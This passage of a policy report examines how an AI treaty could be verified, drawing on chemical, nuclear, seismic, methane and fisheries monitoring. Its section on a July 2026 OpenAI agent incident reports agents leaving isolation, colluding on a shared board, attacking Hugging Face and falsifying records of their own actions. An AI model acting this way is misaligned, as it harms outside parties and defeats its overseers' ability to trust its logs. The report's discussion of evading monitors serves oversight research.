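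A missing report may also have an innocent explanation. In May 2014 six states had still not submitted their initial declarations on chemical activities: Kiribati, Solomon Islands, Somalia, Timor-Leste, Tonga and Vanuatu. OPCW staff sent formal notes and met representatives of all six. A year later only Kiribati and Tonga had yet to submit, an improvement the OPCW attributed to this effort. Small or overstretched administrations are a more likely explanation for the six missing declarations than secret weapons factories. Revill and colleagues note that governments have often underestimated how much work and money it takes to implement a treaty at home.

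When Russia withheld its data in 2023, by contrast, the United States treated the refusal as a violation, because Russia had filed for twelve years and plainly could have continued. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether a party was able to report as well as whether it did.

Some parties don't report problems because doing so would cost them money. *Exploring the Future of WMD Compliance and Enforcement*, by Revill, Ghionis and Zarkan, describes a UN workshop where participants discussed states that had failed to report disease outbreaks as international health rules require, partly because of the economic damage a report can bring. Participants argued that punishment was unsuitable in such cases and preferred to help states build the capacity to comply. An AI company that reports a serious accident may likewise lose customers. But the largest AI companies can already afford to prepare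 a report, so helping them build capacity would do little to change their incentives.

A wrong report raises the most serious doubts because it may be a clerical error or a deliberate lie. Syria declared a chemical arsenal, and other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals removed from its territory in 2014. Inspectors could confirm the destruction of every declared item without learning whether the list was complete. The OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to examine gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declarations, and the team was still trying to resolve them in mid-2024 (OPCW, 2024). CBW Events, a specialist publisher on chemical and biological weapons, reports that most member states considered the declarations incomplete and that Syria lost some of its privileges under the treaty.

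### What AI developers report now

No treaty requires declarations about frontier AI, but several laws require companies to report. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and imposes the most requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. Developers can also report voluntarily through the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, on how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI.

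| Scheme | Main content | Frequency | Recipient | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice of a systemic-risk model; technical file with training computation and energy use; serious incidents | Notice within two weeks; file kept up to date; incidents without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office, which gets the technical file on request | Documents; a template for the public summary of training data |
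| EU Code of Practice (voluntary way to show compliance) | Safety framework; report on each model's risks and safeguards; incidents | Model report by release, with updates at least every six months for the most capable models; first incident report within 2 to 15 days | AI Office | Standard form for basic model facts; prose for safety reports |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new model; risks from internal use; critical incidents | Framework reviewed yearly; internal-use summaries normally every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The public, and the state's Office of Emergency Services | Mostly prose |
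| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework; critical incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | The public, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Mostly prose |
| OECD Hiroshima framework | Answers about risk management, security and governance | Yearly updates | The public | Common questionnaire with free-text answers |

These reports deal mainly with models and company procedures. None of the European, Californian, New York or OECD schemes requires a company to regularly list every AI chip it owns and where each one is. The European technical file comes closest to what a treaty reviewer would want, because it includes the computation used in training. But the AI Office has to ask for that file, and the figure in it covers only one model. Reviewers could not add up the figures from such files to find out how a company used its chips over the year.

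Similar words in two laws can also cover different events. Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, but nobody gets hurt. A company that follows the EU's Code of Practice should report the breach within five days. In California, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The same company could report the theft to the EU but not to California without breaking either set of rules. An official comparing the two records would need to know this before treating the difference as suspicious.

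Comparing reports is still useful where the reporting duties overlap. A company that must report one accident to several regulators has to keep its accounts consistent, much as a chemical importer has to expect that the exporter will also file a report. Regulators would need permission to share the reports, and a common incident number would help them match them.

AI companies' reports are mostly prose, so software cannot check them as it could check a missile database. In a database, a program can find a missing serial number or a sum that doesn't add up. It can also check that a safety report has a required heading, but the text under that heading may not answer the question. The OECD's common questionnaire makes companies' answers easier to compare, but companies answer in free text and can choose how specific to be. For a treaty, the most useful change would be to add a short set of fixed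 fields, such as computation used, training dates, sites and chip counts, with a prose explanation.

### Krawec's two proposals

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes. Two of her proposals concern reporting. She rates the feasibility of compulsory hardware inventories as low at present and that of voluntary reporting as medium.

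The hardware inventory is modelled on the itemised list of nuclear material that a facility must submit to the agency, with the quantity, form and location of each item. For a data centre, the list would include chips, processors, memory, storage, network equipment and cooling systems, and the company would send it privately to a central authority. The AI version should be easier in one way, because inspectors can count chips and read their serial numbers, whereas nuclear material often comes as powder, liquid or gas, which a plant can measure only with some error.

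Krawec's low rating concerns politics, because no international body has the power to demand these lists and she considers such a body essential. The chemical treaty suggests a more gradual route. A national regulator could require inventories from data centres in its own country, and a later agreement could oblige governments to pass them on. Rival states could not check one another at first, but companies would already have the records when a treaty was agreed. The low rating is therefore a poor reason to leave inventories out of treaty planning, especially because they would supply the baseline that current AI laws lack.

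Voluntary reporting could start sooner. The nuclear agency lets states supply additional trade data, or report monthly or quarterly where the rules require only a yearly report. Krawec suggests that AI developers could similarly publish incident reports, summaries of their computing use, and detailed results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. Many developers already publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and tests. Krawec expects some would disclose more in the hope of avoiding stricter laws.

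That motive may lead companies to publish more without giving reviewers the facts they need, since a company can publish what reflects well on it and leave out the rest. The nuclear scheme also differs because its voluntary reports supplement binding ones. If a state leaves out something it has to declare, the omission is evidence of a breach, but reviewers can infer very little when a company skips a voluntary report, because it has broken no promise. Experience with the ban on biological weapons is also discouraging, since Revill and colleagues describe participation in its annual information exchange as limited even though states have a political commitment to take part.

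Voluntary reports are more promising as a way to test forms and definitions before they become compulsory. Companies could find out, for example, whether a "chip" means a single processor or a board with several, and how to list hardware that they rent to someone else. They could also test how quickly an inventory goes out of date. Data centres often replace and move equipment, so a yearly list would soon be wrong even if everyone was honest. To keep its records current, New START combined full lists twice a year with a notice of each movement, and a chip inventory would probably need both.

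## Sorting sensor data and automatic alerts

A company might file a chip inventory twice a year, but a power meter on its data centre takes readings all day. Nobody can read them all, so a program has to pick out the few that a person should look at. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) has been sorting sensor data in this way for more than 25 years, even though its treaty has not entered into force.

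### How the CTBTO turns signals into a bulletin

Seismic stations around the world send their recordings to the International Data Centre in Vienna. A program there compares the average strength of each signal over a short window with its average over a longer one. If the short-term average rises well above the long-term one, the program registers a detection. A second program then checks whether detections at several stations could have come from a single event, given how long seismic waves take to travel. It produces three successive lists of events, and analysts work on the third.

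| List | Time after the signals arrive | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| First automatic list | 1 hour | Events from the main seismic stations and underwater sound stations |
| Second automatic list | 4 hours | The same search with low-frequency sound in the air and data from auxiliary seismic stations |
| Third automatic list | 6 hours | The same search with more auxiliary data |
| Analysts' list | After human review | Every event that analysts accept, correct or add |
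| Published bulletin | After human review | Events from the analysts' list that enough stations recorded |

According to the CTBTO, analysts review every event on the third list. They delete events that did not happen, separate events the program merged, and add events it missed. In 2013 the third list had 54,327 events, or about 149 a day, and the analysts' list had 42,782. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham report in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB* that the published bulletin has had 34,000 to 39,000 events a year since 2009, except in 2011.

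Analysts change the automatic list more than the event totals suggest. Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, count 1.27 million events on the third automatic list and 945,000 on the analysts' list between June 1999 and May 2023. A comparison from 2023 found that about 20% of the events on the analysts' list were missing from the third automatic list. If that share applies to the whole period, only about 756,000 of the analysts' events came from the automatic list, which means analysts rejected roughly 40% of the automatic events.

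The first, one-hour list is even less reliable. Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness*, compared 587,407 events from that list with the analysts' list and found no match for more than 58% of them. A government that reacted to events on the one-hour list would therefore react to a false event more often than not.

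The CTBTO also limits its analysts' work by leaving small events out of the bulletin. The number of events rises exponentially as magnitude falls, so a slightly lower threshold would give analysts many more events to review. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same trade-off if they lowered the size of training run that triggers an alert.

The bulletin gives the time, place and size of an event, but the treaty leaves it to states to judge whether the event was a violation. States can obtain the original signals and have their own scientists repeat the analysis. Some have national data centres for this purpose, including Israel, where two of Cohen's co-authors work. If the treaty were in force, a state that remained suspicious could ask for an inspection, which the treaty's executive council would have to approve.

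The automatic system detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea carried out between 2006 and 2017. The bulletin listed about 760,000 events between 1999 and 2023, so about one in 127,000 was a nuclear test.

### What machine learning changed

The CTBTO began working with machine-learning researchers in 2009, and the main result is a program called NET-VISA. The older program tries combinations of detections at each point on a grid covering the Earth, while NET-VISA starts from the detections and proposes events that could explain them. It discards a proposed event if the detections are more probable without it than with it. It uses the analysts' recent decisions to estimate what each station is likely to record.

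*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that NET-VISA reduced missed events by 60%. The reduction was similar, about 55%, in routine operation between July 2018 and July 2019. The older program found 70% of the events in the published bulletin and NET-VISA found 86%, so the share missed fell from 30% to 14%.

NET-VISA improved much less on false events. About 56% of the older program's events had no counterpart in the bulletin, compared with 53% of NET-VISA's, although some of these were real events too small to publish. The developers accepted false events more readily than missed ones. When they decided how much past data the program should learn from, they counted a missed event as ten times as bad as a false one.

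Machine learning made the CTBTO's record more complete, but it also gave analysts more to check. The CTBTO added NET-VISA, a machine learning program, to its older program instead of replacing it. Since January 2018, analysts have reviewed the older program's list first and then NET-VISA's additional events. In one trial, NET-VISA proposed 116 more events from three days of data that analysts had already finished reviewing. They accepted 42, six of which were clear enough for the bulletin.

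NET-VISA learns mostly from earthquakes, and a secret nuclear test could take place where earthquakes are rare. The program gives events in unusual places a lower score. For North Korea's 2013 test, the location lowered the score by 12.7 points, but the total was still 821.5. The penalty could matter more for a small explosion that only a few stations recorded.

Cohen and colleagues instead filtered out false events by imitating how analysts reject them. Analysts look at the stations that recorded nothing as well as those that recorded a signal. If a working station near the supposed event recorded nothing, the event probably did not happen, and the detections elsewhere had other causes. A simple filter that used this information removed 59% of false events while keeping 95% of real ones. A version that used only the recorded signals removed 35% of false events.

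The researchers tested the filter on a year of data with 61,658 events. If 42% of these were real, as in the whole collection, the filter would have removed about 21,300 false events but also about 1,280 real ones, which could include a secret test. Until such a filter removes fewer real events, the CTBTO would do better to use it to decide which events analysts look at first than to delete any.

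Cohen and colleagues deliberately left an event's location out of the final decision, because a filter that often rejected events from a certain region would show a government where to hold a test. Similarly, a filter for AI data centres that routinely dismissed alerts from small sites would encourage a cheat to use small sites.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an AI treaty body checks 1,000 data centres every day, and an innocent data centre sets off an alert in 0.1% of checks. The number of false alarms in a year is:

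1,000 × 365 × 0.001 = 365

Suppose also that two violations happen that year, each visible on one day, and that the check detects 80% of violations. The body can then expect 1.6 real alerts on average, and the share of alerts that are real is:

1.6 / (1.6 + 365) ≈ 0.44%

The check gives the right answer for an innocent data centre 99.9% of the time, yet more than 99% of its alerts are false, because innocent days far outnumber violations. An official who knew only the 0.1% error rate might think an alert almost proves cheating.

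A second check can make the alerts much more useful. Suppose it lets through 5% of the false alerts and 90% of the real ones, and that its errors have nothing to do with those of the first check. About 18.3 false alerts and 1.44 real ones will remain:

1.44 / (1.44 + 18.25) ≈ 7.3%

Reviewers would have about 20 alerts a year, which a small team could investigate properly. They would still have to treat each one as probably innocent. The second check also lowers the chance of catching a given violation from 80% to 72%.

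Most of the improvement disappears if both checks make errors for the same reason. Suppose half the false alerts come from cooling equipment whose power use resembles AI training, and the second check also relies on power use. The second check would let through all 182.5 of those and 5% of the others, leaving about 192 false alerts. Less than 1% of the remaining alerts would be real. A second check should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as network traffic, even if another power meter would be more accurate.

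Reviewers can also wait to see whether an alert repeats. A training run that lasts for weeks gives the sensor many chances to detect it. If false alarms occurred at random, two on successive days at the same site would happen only about once in three years across the 1,000 data centres. But a cooling pump can set off the same alarm every day, and a party that knew reviewers waited for a repeat could train a model in short bursts to avoid one.

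The frequency of checks matters as much as their accuracy. Kimpson's single-chip power monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. A single false alarm is too little evidence for a firm estimate, but the calculation shows why a monitor would have to combine readings from many chips before alerting anyone.

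### Methane alerts

Better sorting does not guarantee that anyone will act on an alert. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) runs the Methane Alert and Response System, which uses more than 30 satellite instruments to find large leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. According to UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), AI tools flagged 80% to 85% of confirmed detections before expert review and enabled analysts to process 12 to 15 times as much data. An analyst verifies every detection the AI flags before UNEP notifies the government or company responsible.

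OGN News reported that the response rate rose from 1% in 2024 to 12% by October 2025. By June 2026, UNEP had sent more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries, and it put the rate at 13% (UNEP, 2026). UNEP counts a response when someone investigates the alert and sends information back, so a response does not necessarily mean that a repair was made.

False alarms are an unlikely explanation for the other 87%, since analysts check the detections. UNEP relies on encouragement, and governments' reactions vary widely. Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026) reports that by 12 November, 13 countries were answering at least 80% of their alerts, and nine of these were answering all of them. Azerbaijan, Canada, Iraq and Libya had reached 80% since June, when the total was ten, so at least one of the original ten must have fallen below 80%.

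The November announcement did not include a new global rate. By then, UNEP had confirmed action at 46 methane sources. It is hard to say what share of the problem these sources represent, because one source can cause many alerts. Some repairs were very valuable, including one to a decades-old leak in Algeria.

The International Energy Agency's guidance, *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, proposes a deadline for each step. For the most urgent leaks, a government official has 24 hours to classify the alert and another 24 to notify the operator. The operator then has ten days to find the source and either fix it or plan a repair. The official has ten more days to verify the operator's response and eight to record the event and report back to UNEP. The whole process would take 30 days, or 60 to 90 for less urgent leaks.

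These deadlines are not binding. The IEA recommends that governments give their officials clear legal authority to demand answers and repairs from operators. An AI treaty should include a duty to respond to alerts from the start, so that failing to answer one would itself be a breach, like failing to file a declaration.

### Fisheries case files

Backlogs can also build up where there is a duty to investigate. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) opens a case when an inspection or an observer on a fishing boat points to a possible violation. The government whose flag the boat flies has to investigate. In August 2026, 8,384 of the commission's 13,537 cases from 2012 to 2025 were open, according to WCPFC's *Progress on CCFS Cases Older Than 24 Months* (2026).

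The number of open cases had fallen from 8,791 in 2024, but less progress had been made than this suggests. The number of closed cases rose by 822 over the same period, and in 581 of these (71%) the government had not completed its investigation. Across all 1,393 cases closed without a completed investigation, the most common reason was that a legal time limit had passed. In many others, the boat's owner no longer existed or the captain or crew had changed. The secretariat had also stopped entering new cases from observers' data for late 2024 onwards while a working group revised the procedure.

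The main difficulty is that cases reach governments without the evidence needed to investigate them. A government can rarely finish an investigation without the observer's report, and typically fewer than a fifth of open cases include one. About 67% of cases based on observers' data remain open, compared with 21% of those that began with a formal request for an investigation. The methane system handles this better because its analysts check the evidence before they contact a government.

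In a draft for a WCPFC working group, the United States proposed that nobody should open a case from an observer's data until the supporting information is available. This would keep hopeless cases out of the system. It could also reward delay, because a case would never start if the supporting report never arrived. The commission could reduce that risk by recording each overdue report as a separate failure.

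The commission has partly moved from single cases to aggregate review. Its annual review is supposed to assess how governments deal with alleged violations, and WCPFC guidance excludes judging individual boats. Under rules adopted in 2023, members look for anomalies in summary tables and review cases more than 104 weeks old. WCPFC's *2025 Final Compliance Monitoring Report* (2026) adds that they use random sampling to correct for large differences in observer numbers between types of fishing. The individual case files still exist.

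Aggregate review works well for frequent, minor failures. A table can show that one government leaves nearly all its cases open, even if nobody can establish what happened on any particular boat. But reviewers can overlook one serious violation in a table with hundreds of late notices. An AI treaty body could use tables for late declarations and unanswered alerts, and open an individual file for every suspected training run above the limit.

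### Machine review of camera footage

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with video. The IAEA had more than 1,300 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities in 2021. Inspectors search the footage for signs that someone has moved nuclear material without declaring it. At some facilities, reviewing one month of footage takes several working days, according to *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*.

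The usual software flags any movement, so a worker crossing the room can trigger it. Researchers have trained neural networks to detect relevant objects instead, such as the casks that hold spent reactor fuel. In tests on footage from one type of nuclear plant, such a network was far more accurate than motion detection.

Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, has begun to use a newer tool. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (Joint Research Centre, 2026), written by the European Commission scientists who built the tool, reports that it can reduce the events for manual review over six months from 700 to 11. In *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the IAEA, explain that they train a separate model for each camera and area of interest because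 facilities and activities differ so much. A general vision model, trained in advance, processes the images, and a small classifier then learns from the inspectors' own examples which images matter.

### Testing and contesting a machine result

The Joint Research Centre states that its tool still finds everything that matters, but gives no figure for missed events. Inspectors who review only the 11 selected events can't discover what was in the other 689, so they would also have to review a random sample of those. If 1% of the discarded events (about seven) were relevant, inspectors would need to review about 240 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is about a third of their original workload.

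Inspectors could spread this work by taking smaller samples from many cameras. But each camera has its own model, so good results from 50 cameras are weak evidence that the 51st has no fault. Inspectors could also mix in old footage of known fuel movements to check whether the tool flags it. This takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but it tests only for tricks inspectors already know. A treaty body probably needs both methods, with larger samples at the sites where a missed event would do the most harm.

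Other experts should also be able to repeat an analysis and get the same result, which is harder when the program keeps learning. NET-VISA updates its statistical assumptions every week using analysts' decisions from the previous 60 days, and its search for the best explanation includes random steps. Two runs on the same signals a month apart could therefore produce different lists, even if nobody tampered with either. To make a result repeatable, a treaty body has to store the original data, the exact version of the program, everything the program had learned by that date, and the starting number for its random steps. A successful repeat shows that nobody altered the result afterwards, but not that the result is correct, because a faulty program would repeat its errors.

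An accused party needs to be able to rerun the program and also to challenge its result, for example by arguing that a sensor was broken, that the training examples were unrepresentative or that an innocent activity would have produced the same score. Access to data and code helps it do this. UNEP publishes key data and code from its methane system, and the developers of NET-VISA planned to release it to authorised users in member states under an open-source licence.

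The simple filter by Cohen and colleagues gives separate scores for the signals' strength and timing, the stations that detected the event, and those that did not. A government can see which score counted against it and dispute it, for example by showing that a station that missed the event was out of order. A more complex program removed 72% of false events, compared with 59% for the simple filter, but its decisions are harder to inspect. Reviewers could reasonably use the complex program to rank alerts and the simple one to explain an accusation. In either case, a person with the authority to reject the program's result should hear the government's objection.

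Giving parties full access to the monitoring program would let them practise evading it, but an accused party needs to know something about the program to answer an accusation based on it. A treaty body could let independent experts from several countries test the current version in private, and give an accused party the version used in its case.

### The records of the OpenAI agent incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 took part in the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how they examined the records as outsiders. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research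 organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the account whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description, and they reported that it had not. A treaty body could copy this arrangement, which tells readers about important gaps without revealing the secret information.

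The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, so they had to request data. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection was too narrow, because such a search is likely to miss agents that used the board but did not join the attack. OpenAI later invited the investigators back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the board. After removing duplicates, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

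The investigators also received 1.2 million entries from the board, mostly fragments of files, which they pieced together into about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have had about seven seconds for each of these roughly 70,000 items, with no time left for the transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

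They therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents searched the records for patterns and selected extracts for the investigators to check. OpenAI provided the computing power, worth roughly $400,000. Wijk and colleagues write that a similar investigation in the same time would have been "completely infeasible" without AI.

To find out whether records were missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This is a good check because it compares two sets of records, but it cannot reveal messages that agents exchanged elsewhere. The investigators found some evidence of such messages, though they judged from the transcripts that other channels carried only a small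 minority of the relevant communication.

In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The cases the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out more convincing forgeries. An AI treaty that relied on a system's own logs would need a separate record that the system could not alter, such as one from a network device outside its control.

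The AI analysts also introduced errors. They wrote more than a thousand pages, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often accepted the point of view of the agents they were studying. The analysts were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate deception by their analysts but were not confident they would have detected it. Using a second copy of the same model to check the first would not have helped much, because both copies could make the same mistakes, just as two power meters can share a false alarm. It would be better to use a model from another developer and give people more time to read the original records.

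Six days were enough to establish the main events and give preliminary answers to the seven questions. METR has also proposed investigating why such behaviour arises, whether particular training runs reinforced it, and whether the developer's remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR expects a full investigation of that kind to take weeks or months.

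## Using open-source and outside information

Sensors only give a treaty body data about the places where it has installed them. The IAEA faced this limit in the 1990s, when several states were found to have carried out undeclared nuclear activities while the agency was checking the material they did declare. It began to collect evidence not produced for inspectors, such as news reports, scientific papers and commercial satellite images. It also considers what governments tell it about one another. Such evidence can lead inspectors to undeclared sites, but the agency does not control who produces it or why, so its staff have to establish whether each important item is genuine.

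### The IAEA's Open Source Information System

The agency has kept open-source material in an internal database, the Open Source Information System (OSIS), since the mid-1990s. At first, analysts searched the web by hand, saved pages as PDFs and ran scripts to upload them (Skoeld, Courbon and Spence, *OSIS 2.0*, 2018). A new version, launched in early 2018, automated much of this work.

The system, as Krawec describes it, uses a list of keywords about nuclear technology and materials to retrieve news reports, government publications, company announcements, journal articles and social media posts. It can also collect photos, video and audio. New items arrive twice a day. Software tags each one with the country, the facility, the publisher or author, and the relevant stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to disposing of spent fuel. The software also predicts how relevant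 the item will be to inspectors.

An analyst then confirms or discards each item and corrects any wrong tags. Each analyst has a portfolio of countries and spends five minutes to an hour a day on this task. The confirmed items go into the agency's roughly annual review of each state, where staff compare them with the state's declarations and the inspectors' results.

The published figures for how much open-source material the IAEA processes are old. *Open Source Information Acquisition, Analysis, and Integration in the IAEA* (Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki, 2009) reports that filters processed thousands of items a day and that analysts reviewed hundreds of them. The agency was then compiling more than 100 state files a year. By 2024 it was applying safeguards (its checks on nuclear material and facilities) in 190 states (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190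 states in 2024*).

If 300 items need review each day and ten analysts each have half an hour for them, they can spend one minute on each item. That is enough time to discard an irrelevant article, but not to find out whether a photograph is genuine. OSIS is therefore mainly a way to sort material, and authentication has to wait until an item matters to a particular question.

Automation can also hide items. A keyword search misses a project whose code name is not on its list, and analysts may never reach an item that the software ranks low. *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges in the Collection* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024) reports that machine learning has improved the collection and review of information. But Skoeld and colleagues considered it essential that analysts still judge an item's relevance and category and decide who should receive it.

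Open sources are especially useful for checking declarations about things that inspectors cannot measure. Many states have accepted an additional protocol, an agreement that requires them to declare some research that involves no nuclear material. If a scientist publishes a paper on uranium enrichment from an institute missing from the declaration, the agency can ask the state about that institute. But Barletta and colleagues caution that finding no evidence of secret work doesn't prove there is none. Common search engines reach only a small part of the available information, so the agency also pays for scientific databases and uses regional centres to collect material in more languages.

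### Authenticating an image or a leaked file

Suppose someone posts a photograph that appears to show thousands of undeclared AI chips in a warehouse. The Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which the UN Human Rights Office and the University of California, Berkeley first published in 2020, explains how to handle such a post so that a court could rely on it. The protocol was written for investigating war crimes and human rights abuses, but a treaty body could follow most of the same steps.

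Investigators save the post immediately because the user or the platform may delete it. They keep the web address, the page's source code, an image of the whole page, the photograph itself and the surrounding comments, and they record who collected it and when. They also compute a hash of the saved file so that they can detect any later change, though not changes made before they saved it. They then log everyone who handles the file to maintain a chain of custody.

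Investigators next try to find the original source by checking the account's history and searching for earlier copies of the photograph. One of the easiest deceptions is to put a new caption on an old picture of a different warehouse, and an image search will often expose it.

The file may also contain metadata, such as the camera model, the time and sometimes the coordinates. Many platforms remove metadata from uploaded photographs, so missing metadata is not a sign of forgery. Metadata that fits the caption is only weak support for it, because free software can rewrite metadata.

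Investigators then compare the picture with the place and time it claims to show. If the photograph shows the outside of the warehouse, they can match its roof, roads and neighbouring buildings with satellite images. Shadows help to establish the time, because the angle of the sun above the horizon follows from a simple rule:

tan(angle) = height of the object / length of its shadow

If a 10-metre lamp post in a photo casts a 17.3-metre shadow, the photo was taken when the sun was 30 degrees above the horizon. On a given date at a given place, the sun usually reaches that height once in the morning and once in the afternoon, and the direction of the shadow shows which it was. A caption that places the photo at noon in Texas in June is wrong, because the sun is far higher then.

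These methods work much less well inside a building. Rows of server racks look much alike, so investigators would need a serial number, a label or some unusual feature of the room. They might establish that the chips are real but be unable to tell where the chips are.

Cryptography can protect a file in storage and transmission, but it can't show that the original was accurate. Investigators still need the independent confirmation that JASON stressed, though a single independent source may be enough. For the warehouse, this source could be a customs record of the delivery or a reading from the local power line.

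The panel also saw a use for what it called clutter, the real variation in a scene that has nothing to do with the question. A seismic record contains faint signals from storms and distant earthquakes that other stations also pick up, so a forger would have to reproduce all of them correctly. The background of a photograph can be used in the same way. Such a check usually shows only that a record is consistent with its claimed origin, but several together can be convincing.

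Commercial satellite images need similar care because companies process them before sale. *Science and Technology for Monitoring and Investigation of WMD Compliance* (Borrett, Hanham and colleagues, 2020) recommends records that let an investigator retrace every processing step from the satellite to the analyst. Companies may also have to share how they calibrate their instruments.

Reviewers can check the names, dates and official forms in leaked documents. In March 2003 the IAEA told the UN Security Council that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. One letter bore the signature of a minister who had left office years before its date. Documents that appeared to describe Iranian work on a nuclear warhead were harder to judge. Iran called them forgeries, but in 2011 the agency judged the information credible overall, partly because material from more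 than ten countries was consistent on the technical content, the people and the dates. That consistency is persuasive only if the countries had separate sources, since a single forger could have supplied several of them.

### What generated images and text change

In June 2025 Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran. News organisations shared what appeared to be security-camera footage of the prison gate exploding. Forensic experts later concluded that the video was probably AI-generated. Confirming that Israel had hit the prison would not have shown that the video was authentic. Reviewers therefore have to authenticate the file as well as confirm the event, especially if they want to rely on a detail that appears only in the file.

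Image generators also weaken checks of internal consistency, because they can easily fill in a plausible background. Comparisons with outside evidence are more reliable. Reviewers can check whether the cranes, vehicles and half-built walls in a photograph of a construction site match that day's satellite images. They have far less outside evidence to compare with a photograph of a server room, so AI agreements are more exposed to this kind of deception than treaties on missiles.

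Some camera makers have responded with cameras that cryptographically sign each picture. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its signing certificates after a user got one of its cameras to sign an image the camera had not taken. Even a sound signature proves only which device produced the file, so someone could still use a trustworthy camera to photograph a fake picture on a good screen.

A different problem for a system like OSIS is that a language model can write a hundred posts about a secret data centre in different styles and languages. A keyword search will retrieve them, and they will appear to come from a hundred people. A party that guesses the keywords could overwhelm analysts with false leads or draw attention away from a real site. As with reposted photographs, analysts would have to trace each claim to its origin before counting sources.

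Language models can also help analysts read all this text, with some limits. Argonne National Laboratory's *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models* describes a test of how well such models identify locations in open-source text. Ambiguous place names, vague descriptions and misinformation often reduce accuracy. The researchers used authoritative geographic data to make the results more reliable. Such data can correct a model that confuses two towns of the same name, but would not expose a false story about a real town.

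### What open sources can do for a treaty

Podvig and Eveleth argue in *Exploring Options for Missile Verification* (2022) that open sources can add to a state's own satellites and sensors but not replace them. Governments entering an arms agreement will probably rely only on data providers they fully control. But a government can show public evidence to others without revealing how good its secret sensors are.

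An example from August 2019 shows how useful open-source information could be. The United States released a very detailed picture of a failed rocket launch in Iran, apparently taken by a government satellite. Independent researchers had already detected the failure in commercial images, and Podvig and Eveleth point out that commercial imagery would have been enough to show that the launch had failed.

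Two other cases show that open sources are much better at revealing construction than performance. In 2021 independent analysts found what looked like more than 200 new missile silos in the Chinese desert. American officials publicly endorsed the findings, although the images left some doubt about the scale of construction. But when the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that flew farther than a treaty allowed, no research institute known for tracking missiles published evidence, according to Kubiak (2021), in *Harnessing transparency potential for missile non-proliferation*. A silo field takes months to build and stays in view, but an image of a parked missile does not show how far it can fly.

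Many discoveries also depend on luck. A fitness app revealed the locations of military bases by publishing its users' exercise routes, and study flashcards that soldiers had put online helped researchers identify nuclear weapons storage sites. Podvig and Eveleth conclude that nobody can make this kind of search systematic, though states also find it hard to predict what will leak. Kubiak adds that nobody can constantly monitor the whole world, so analysts need a trigger, such as a rumour, an export record or a government statement, to know where to look. A lack of open-source findings about a site may therefore mean only that nobody has looked.

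Private analysts can correct governments, but they too may have an agenda. Podvig and Eveleth note that governments are at least somewhat accountable for their judgements, while the motives of private groups can be harder to assess. They propose more peer review and more openness about data and methods. But images can be expensive and the software opaque, so few outsiders may be able to repeat the work. JASON warned that one false alarm can do lasting and disproportionate damage to a treaty's credibility. The panel also worried that governments may treat their own citizens as spies for supplying evidence.

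### The dispute over the IAEA's state-level approach

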